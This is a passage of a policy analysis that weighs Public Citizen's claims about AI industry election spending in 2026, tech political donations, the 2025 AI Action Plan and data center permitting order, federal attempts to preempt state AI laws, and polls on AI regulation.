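AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tally by White that Stan cites. Most of the money went to primaries. According to Sledge's analysis of federal records, published a few days before the election, the two main networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending on contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

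The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the pro-safeguards network. Party evidently mattered more in those races than which side of the AI debate paid for the ads.

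Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, called the result the Democrats' best since Watergate by some measures, but did not think AI had decided it, except in certain local races and ballot measures. A poll cited in Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption and the cost of living. Many of the industry's candidates would have lost in a wave this large even if no voter had known who funded them. Voters' views were clearer on the ballot measures, where they rejected data centers in 40 of 41.

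Public Citizen researcher Rick Claypool gave an explanation somewhat at odds with Gilbert's. He told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That may well be true, and it implies that money buys much less influence on an issue voters care about. Most voters in 2024 had no strong opinion on crypto regulation, so a politician could give the industry what it wanted at little risk. AI has become too prominent for that. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

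On this evidence, the AI industry's money did not decide many competitive elections in 2026. It may have decided some primaries, and the winners in safe seats will now be in Congress for years. How the new Congress will vote on AI is unknown, because it does not meet until January. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. If Congress passes it, the second premise will look weak for AI, whatever the crypto industry achieved. If the bills stall again, Public Citizen will have a better case, but it will still need to separate the effect of election money from other possible causes of the deadlock.

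### Public Citizen's $1.1 billion

The group's largest figure for tech money dates from November 2025, when Republicans in Congress were trying to preempt state AI laws. *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025) puts Big Tech's spending "to distort federal policy" at more than $1.1 billion: $764.5 million in political spending since the start of the 2024 election cycle, $314 million in lobbying, and $48.6 million for Trump's inauguration and the new White House ballroom. In Public Citizen's release *$1.1 Billion in Big Tech Political Spending Fuels Attacks* (2025), which includes no statement from Gilbert, Weissman said the industry was getting "a massive return on investment."

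The sums add up correctly, but the $764.5 million total includes everything that 13 tech donors spent on politics, for any cause. Elon Musk gave $351 million of it. Another $116 million came from Jeffrey Yass and his wife, Janine, whom Claypool counts as Big Tech because Yass invests in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Elsewhere, Claypool calls Yass a conservative megadonor. The report's figure of 74 percent for the Republican-leaning share of the money depends almost entirely on the Musk and Yass entries.

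| Donors included | Total | From Republican-leaning donors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | $764.5 million | $567.6 million | 74% |
| Without Musk | $413.5 million | $216.6 million | 52% |
| Without Musk and the Yasses | $297.5 million | $100.6 million | 34% |

Without Musk and the Yasses, the donors Claypool labels Democratic gave $102.8 million, slightly more than the Republican donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave the most in this group, $50 million. Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has supported AI safety groups for years, so it is odd to count his money as spending for the industry's profits.

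One correction strengthens Claypool's case. He listed $50 million from Greg Brockman as single-issue or bipartisan money, partly based on pledges. By the time of his June 2026 report, the Brockmans had given $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. If half of Brockman's $50 million counts as Republican, the Republican share without Musk rises from 52 to 58 percent.

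The other two parts are also broad. The $314 million covers nine months of lobbying on every subject by electronics and internet companies, including Samsung and eBay. The $48.6 million includes $22 million that Google paid to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from YouTube. That money went to the ballroom.

Even if donors gain access whatever cause they had in mind, as Claypool could argue, the $1.1 billion does not measure what the industry spent to block AI rules. The press release implies that it does by saying that the money "fueled" the attack on state laws. The argument about access is fair in the case of Musk, who gave mostly to elect Trump and then ran a government office, because a president who owes a donor a favor can return it on AI as easily as on anything else.

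A Public Citizen report from spring 2026 lists, company by company, political donations alongside policy reversals and executives' praise for Trump. The Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, puts total donations at $653 million in its newsletter *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*, and adds that the administration dropped or settled major investigations into every company included. The newsletter's approach is more promising because a dropped case is a specific decision that someone could trace. Still, a dropped case after a donation does not prove that the donation influenced the decision, because the administration might have dropped the case anyway.

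Claypool's June 2026 count is narrower and much more useful. It covers only contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations to super PACs and similar committees, and leaves out executives' personal donations. The total was $517 million by the end of March, including $60 million (about 12 percent) from AI and Big Tech companies and $189 million from crypto companies. Second-quarter filings raised the total to $646 million. Gilbert then said in Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) that the cost of living had "taken a backseat to covert plans to shield crypto from regulation", and she blamed "this massive influx of dark money." But the $646 million came from disclosed donations by named corporations, and a donation total cannot show why Congress neglected the cost of living.

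### Anthropic's $20 million

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to groups that oppose regulation. Public First Action, a dark money group, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Apart from Anthropic's gift, the sources of most of that money are not publicly known.

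Anthropic allowed Public First Action to spend its gift only on educating the public about AI policy, not on elections. The restriction has limited practical effect when a group has other money, because each dollar Anthropic gives for education frees another for campaigning. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the super PAC that supported Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a related super PAC.

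Gilbert has not addressed Anthropic's $20 million gift in her statements on election money. Her August 2025 objection was partly to the policies such money would bring about, and that part does not apply to Anthropic's gift, which supports stricter rules than Leading the Future wants. In 2026 she said voters should settle elections, "not profit-driven corporations", a description that includes Anthropic. Claypool mentions the $20 million among the corporate money missing from federal filings, without praising or condemning it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from a nonprofit that favors much the same reforms, counts Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen among donors who have given over $180 million to buy influence.

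To be consistent, Public Citizen would have to object to both. A company that pays to promote safeguards may sincerely want them and still prefer the version that suits it best, as Anthropic's draft bill suggests. But objecting to both would mean opposing the money behind much of the organized resistance to Leading the Future. AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on the 2026 races, according to Curi. Without that money, Bores would have faced an $8 million attack with little help.

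### Reforms and the free-speech objection

Claypool's June report lists three reforms. The DISCLOSE Act would make groups that spend on elections name their large donors. The Abolish Super PACs Act aims to end unlimited giving to super PACs. The third reform, a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*, would need approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In August 2025, Gilbert called for money-in-politics reforms but didn't specify any.

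Opponents of spending limits argue that campaigning costs money, so a limit on spending is a limit on speech. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court called the idea of restricting some speakers to amplify others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment." On this view, the government may act against bribery but not persuasion, and the majority in *Citizens United* held that independent spending does not corrupt. Opponents also worry that incumbents would write the limits and so regulate the groups that campaign against them. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed a proposed constitutional amendment to allow such limits in 2014, partly because it feared Congress would use the power against critics. Public Citizen is a nonprofit corporation, so a loosely worded amendment could restrict its own advocacy.

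Campaign Legal Center replies that unlimited spending undercuts the First Amendment because a few very rich people drown out everyone else. The 2026 results support this argument less than one might expect. Voters heard the industry's ads and often voted the other way, and opponents of data centers won nearly everywhere. The argument is stronger for a Texas primary in which one group paid for nearly half of the winner's advertising.

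Disclosure is easier to defend, and eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld disclosure rules, though donors to unpopular causes have a real interest in privacy. Among AI groups, the DISCLOSE Act would probably reveal more about Public First Action than about Leading the Future, whose super PACs already name their donors. A constitutional amendment that covered only corporations would still let the Brockmans and Musk spend as much of their own money as they liked, because the Court's protection for individual spending dates from *Buckley*.

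## Whether the July 2025 AI Action Plan served the industry

Public Citizen's third premise is that AI policy serves the industry against the public's wishes. Its main example is the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published on July 23, 2025. The same day, Trump signed three executive orders on data center permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in federal purchasing. The orders bind agencies within the limits of the president's powers, but the plan is only advice to them.

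Public Citizen responded that day with a press release, *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*, which carried statements from J.B. Branch, Robert Weissman and Lisa Gilbert. The release conflates the plan with the orders, and it wrongly says the plan revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, which Trump had already revoked on January 20. The data center order did revoke a different Biden order, on AI infrastructure, which may explain the mistake.

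### What the plan contains

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. Under the innovation pillar, agencies are to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden in case they "unduly burden AI innovation." The pillar also supports worker retraining, models that anyone may download and modify, and research into why AI systems behave as they do.

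The infrastructure pillar calls for a larger electricity grid, and for faster permits and federal land for data centers, chip factories and power plants. The international pillar proposes selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries. It also proposes that the government work with AI companies to test their advanced models for national security risks.

Some of the plan is regulation. It would require research institutions that take federal money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the administration wanted to enforce this rather than trust the institutions to comply. But nothing in the plan would require AI developers to test a model before release or publish the results.

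### Gilbert's criticism of the data center order

Gilbert attacked "the EO" and did not discuss the plan itself. Her description fits only the executive order on data center permits. She said the order allows new data centers without environmental review or local input, called it "a fossil fuel subsidy in disguise", and said it "will seemingly hand billions in public funds" to energy and technology companies.

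The claim about environmental review is too strong. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major federal actions, such as issuing a permit or funding a project. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), narrows that duty. Agencies are to create new exemptions for actions that normally have no significant environmental effect. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost presumably does not count as a major federal action, so it would not trigger a review. The Environmental Protection Agency is also to speed up permits by changing its rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws. But those laws still apply, and agencies must still review projects outside the exemptions.

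The permitting order does not mention local input. It gives no agency the power to overrule local zoning, and local opposition has remained effective, as the ballot measures of November 2026 showed. But residents can often comment during federal reviews, so fewer reviews would give them fewer chances to do so. Local governments also have much less say over what happens on federal land. A Public Citizen contribution to Tech Policy Press, *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, raised a different danger, that Trump would use emergency powers to push projects through while legal challenges dragged on. That prediction concerns other presidential powers, which the permitting order does not rely on.

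Gilbert's claim about fossil fuels is better supported. The order makes gas pipelines, gas turbines and coal power equipment eligible for support when data centers depend on them. It also names nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar. The Biden order that it revoked had offered federal sites to AI developers on condition that they bring new clean power. The new order lists the fuels openly, and much of the money could go to chips or reactors instead. Still, a gas plant built mainly to serve a data center could qualify for a federal loan or grant.

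Gilbert's figure of billions is a guess, which she signals with "seemingly". The order directs the Commerce Department to launch an initiative that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. It sets no amount for this support, which depends on Congress having provided the money. The only large figure in the order is $500 million, and it applies to companies, which can qualify for support by committing that much of their own capital.

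### Whether Big Tech wrote the plan

Weissman made a broader charge, saying "This is an AI plan written by Big Tech." Taken literally, that is wrong. The encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, as the main staff drafter, and Ball had come from a free-market research center, not a technology company. But David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan, is a venture capitalist, and the podcast he co-hosts helped host the event where Trump launched it. Weissman presumably meant that the companies got what they wanted, which can be checked against the requests they had put in writing.

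The science office had asked for public comments in February 2025 and received more than 10,000. OpenAI's came from its vice president of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025). The other two submissions in the table are Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) and a letter from Anthropic (2025).

| Request in March 2025 | Who made it | What happened in July 2025 |
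|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centers or their power supply | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | In the plan and the order |
| Exemptions from federal environmental review | OpenAI | In the plan and the order, for actions with normally minor effects |
| Loans, tax credits and government purchase guarantees | OpenAI | In the order, with no sums |
| Federal capacity to test advanced models for security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic | In the plan |
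| Preemption of state laws on advanced models | OpenAI, Google | Not in the plan, which would use federal funding as pressure instead |
| Freedom to train AI on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Not in the plan |
| A national approach to privacy | Google | Not in the plan |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Stronger enforcement in the plan, but the administration had just reopened sales of one Nvidia chip to China |

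The plan gave the companies much of what they wanted on infrastructure but less on law. But the legal omissions are weak evidence that the administration resisted the companies. Preemption and privacy need legislation, which the plan avoided altogether, and the White House had supported the state AI law moratorium in Congress. Copyright was largely a matter for the courts, though Trump took the companies' side on it in his speech launching the plan.

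For the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan compared the plan with 755 comments from organizations and found that it reflected many of the industry's comments. Many organizations, including some that mostly favored light regulation, had also asked for safeguards on high-risk uses of AI, but the plan contained none. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in were worried about copyright, which the plan did not mention. This is Weissman's best evidence, because the administration had heard from both companies and the public and acted on far more of what the companies said.

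Some of the plan came from neither. Only a few organizations had prioritized "woke AI", but the administration set a new condition for companies by deciding to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The energy policy was also partly the administration's own. Lehane had asked for gas pipelines and for quicker permits for solar arrays and wind farms, but the order names neither solar nor wind. Other additions, such as the review of past trade commission cases, helped the industry even though it had not prominently asked for them.

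The companies also disagreed with each other. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own, and it welcomed the sections on permits, testing and safety research. But it objected to the chip sales and wanted the government to require developers to report publicly on their safety testing. By contrast, Doug Kelly, who heads a group funded by Meta, called the plan "a giant leap forward", according to The New Lede's *Trump AI plan would "ramp up exploitation" of people and the environment* (2025).

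### The argument from competition with China

The administration explains all this by saying that the United States is in a race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Because China has expanded its electricity grid quickly while American capacity has stagnated, the administration treats slow permits as a national security problem as well as a commercial one. Supporters outside government made the same case, including the free-market think tank R Street in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The plan also quotes Vice President Vance's warning that heavy regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", which is close to Stigler's argument for regulating less.

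If officials sincerely believed this, they would have wanted fast permits and light rules whatever the companies had asked for, so a match between requests and results does not prove capture. The timing also complicates Public Citizen's argument. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so before anyone submitted a comment. In January 2025 he also declared "global AI dominance" to be national policy, and the companies then wrote their submissions to fit it. Lehane's letter opens with that policy statement and quotes Vance, as Google's does. Lehane presented the loans, tax credits and purchase guarantees as "solutions already proposed by this Administration," so on that item, at least, OpenAI was endorsing the government's idea.

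The companies had been making the argument about China for years, and they use it to support requests that have little to do with China. Lehane told the government that without a right to train on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over." Officials who came from the technology industry may have absorbed such arguments long before they took office, and a comparison of comments would not reveal this kind of cultural capture.

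The chip sales support Public Citizen's case better than anything in the plan does. In April 2025 the administration restricted exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running advanced models. It reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Nvidia had lobbied for the change, and a government that wanted above all to beat China would not obviously sell it chips. The administration argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be right, but Anthropic thought the sales would squander an advantage, and cited the plan's own words on denying computing power to adversaries.

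Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) describes how the government later made Anthropic block foreigners from using two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An administration that simply did what AI companies wanted would not have done this. But Anthropic had been on poor terms with the White House, so its treatment is weak evidence of how much influence Nvidia or Meta had.

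### Withholding money from states

State legislators worried most about the plan's federal funding provision, which would keep federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules while leaving room for "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation." The plan doesn't define "burdensome" or "prudent".

After the declaration, the Action Plan makes a narrower recommendation, that agencies with discretionary AI programs consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. Under this wording, a state with strict rules on AI in hiring might keep a grant for weather research, because the rules would not affect the research. Branch says states must either stop protecting their residents "or lose federal funding", which leaves out both the caveat and this condition.

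But he was right to see a threat. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* pointed out that the clause could let agencies reward or punish states at their discretion, and gave the example of a $100 million National Science Foundation program for AI research at universities. Reason generally favors deregulation, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate. A legislature that can't tell which laws would cost its universities money may decide not to pass any, so the clause could deter legislation even if agencies never withheld funding. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan thought it unclear whether the clause reached any existing program, but saw it as a possible warning to states.

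### The 99–1 vote and later attempts at preemption

The funding clause came three weeks after Congress refused to restrict state AI laws through legislation. The House had passed a budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate version tied it to states' broadband money. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* and Reason Foundation both recount that state legislators, campaigners for children's online safety and Republican governors objected. A compromise between Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn collapsed, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

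The Senate's rejection of preemption is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim of capture. OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption, the White House supported it, and large technology companies were spending heavily on lobbying at the time, but almost every senator in a Republican Senate voted against it. Public Citizen counted the vote as its own victory. In *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, Beller, Branch and colleagues wrote that "we fought back—and won", which is hard to reconcile with a Congress that the companies control. They also reported that 28 states had enacted laws on election deepfakes and 45 had some form of law on intimate deepfakes, often with help from Public Citizen, so the industry had not captured state legislatures on those subjects.

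The margin does exaggerate the opposition. Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise failed, and others presumably also saw no point in defending a measure that was going to lose. The industry was not united either, since Anthropic had opposed the moratorium as too blunt.

Public Citizen replies that the companies and their allies kept trying by other routes, and the record supports this. Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill in late 2025 and failed again. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and it called for a federal law to override state rules,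 with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Lehane's letter had acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress." According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the December order with much the same argument. But a lawsuit or a funding threat can discourage a state even if the government would eventually lose in court.

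In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. In October, Anthropic released its own draft, which would preempt state law more narrowly.

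By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a general preemption law, and the state laws remained. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Supporters of preemption have also had to compromise. In 2025 they wanted ten years without state rules and proposed no federal rules in return. A year later, the leading House draft would block state rules for only three years and make audits compulsory. The companies' continued push for preemption shows that they want it, but capture requires that they get it, and they have repeatedly failed in Congress.

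### What the public wants

Just before the plan's release, more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and civil rights groups published a rival statement, the People's AI Action Plan. They argued that lobbyists for technology and oil companies should not write the rules for AI at the expense of workers, families, and clean air and water. The statement shows that organized opposition was broad, but it doesn't measure public opinion, because the groups were self-selected.

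Surveys are better evidence. Gallup questioned 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, shortly before the plan came out. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. The survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is unlikely to have wanted this answer, since former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded it to strengthen America's position against China.

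In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults a different question, whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough and 21 percent said too far. In a separate Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, 56 percent also said not far enough, so it is hard to attribute the public's view to ignorance of the technology.

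These results support Public Citizen on the general direction of policy. The plan put speed first and added no safety requirements for developers, and most Americans would have chosen otherwise. The results do not support the headline Public Citizen has promoted, that huge majorities want AI stopped immediately, because accepting some delay to get rules is a much milder position. Neither question mentioned China, so the surveys did not test whether people would still choose the rules if they accepted the administration's account of the race with China. The questions were also about regulation in general. A respondent who wants AI to be safe may have no view on preemption or environmental exemptions, or may want the cheaper electricity that the administration says new power plants will bring.
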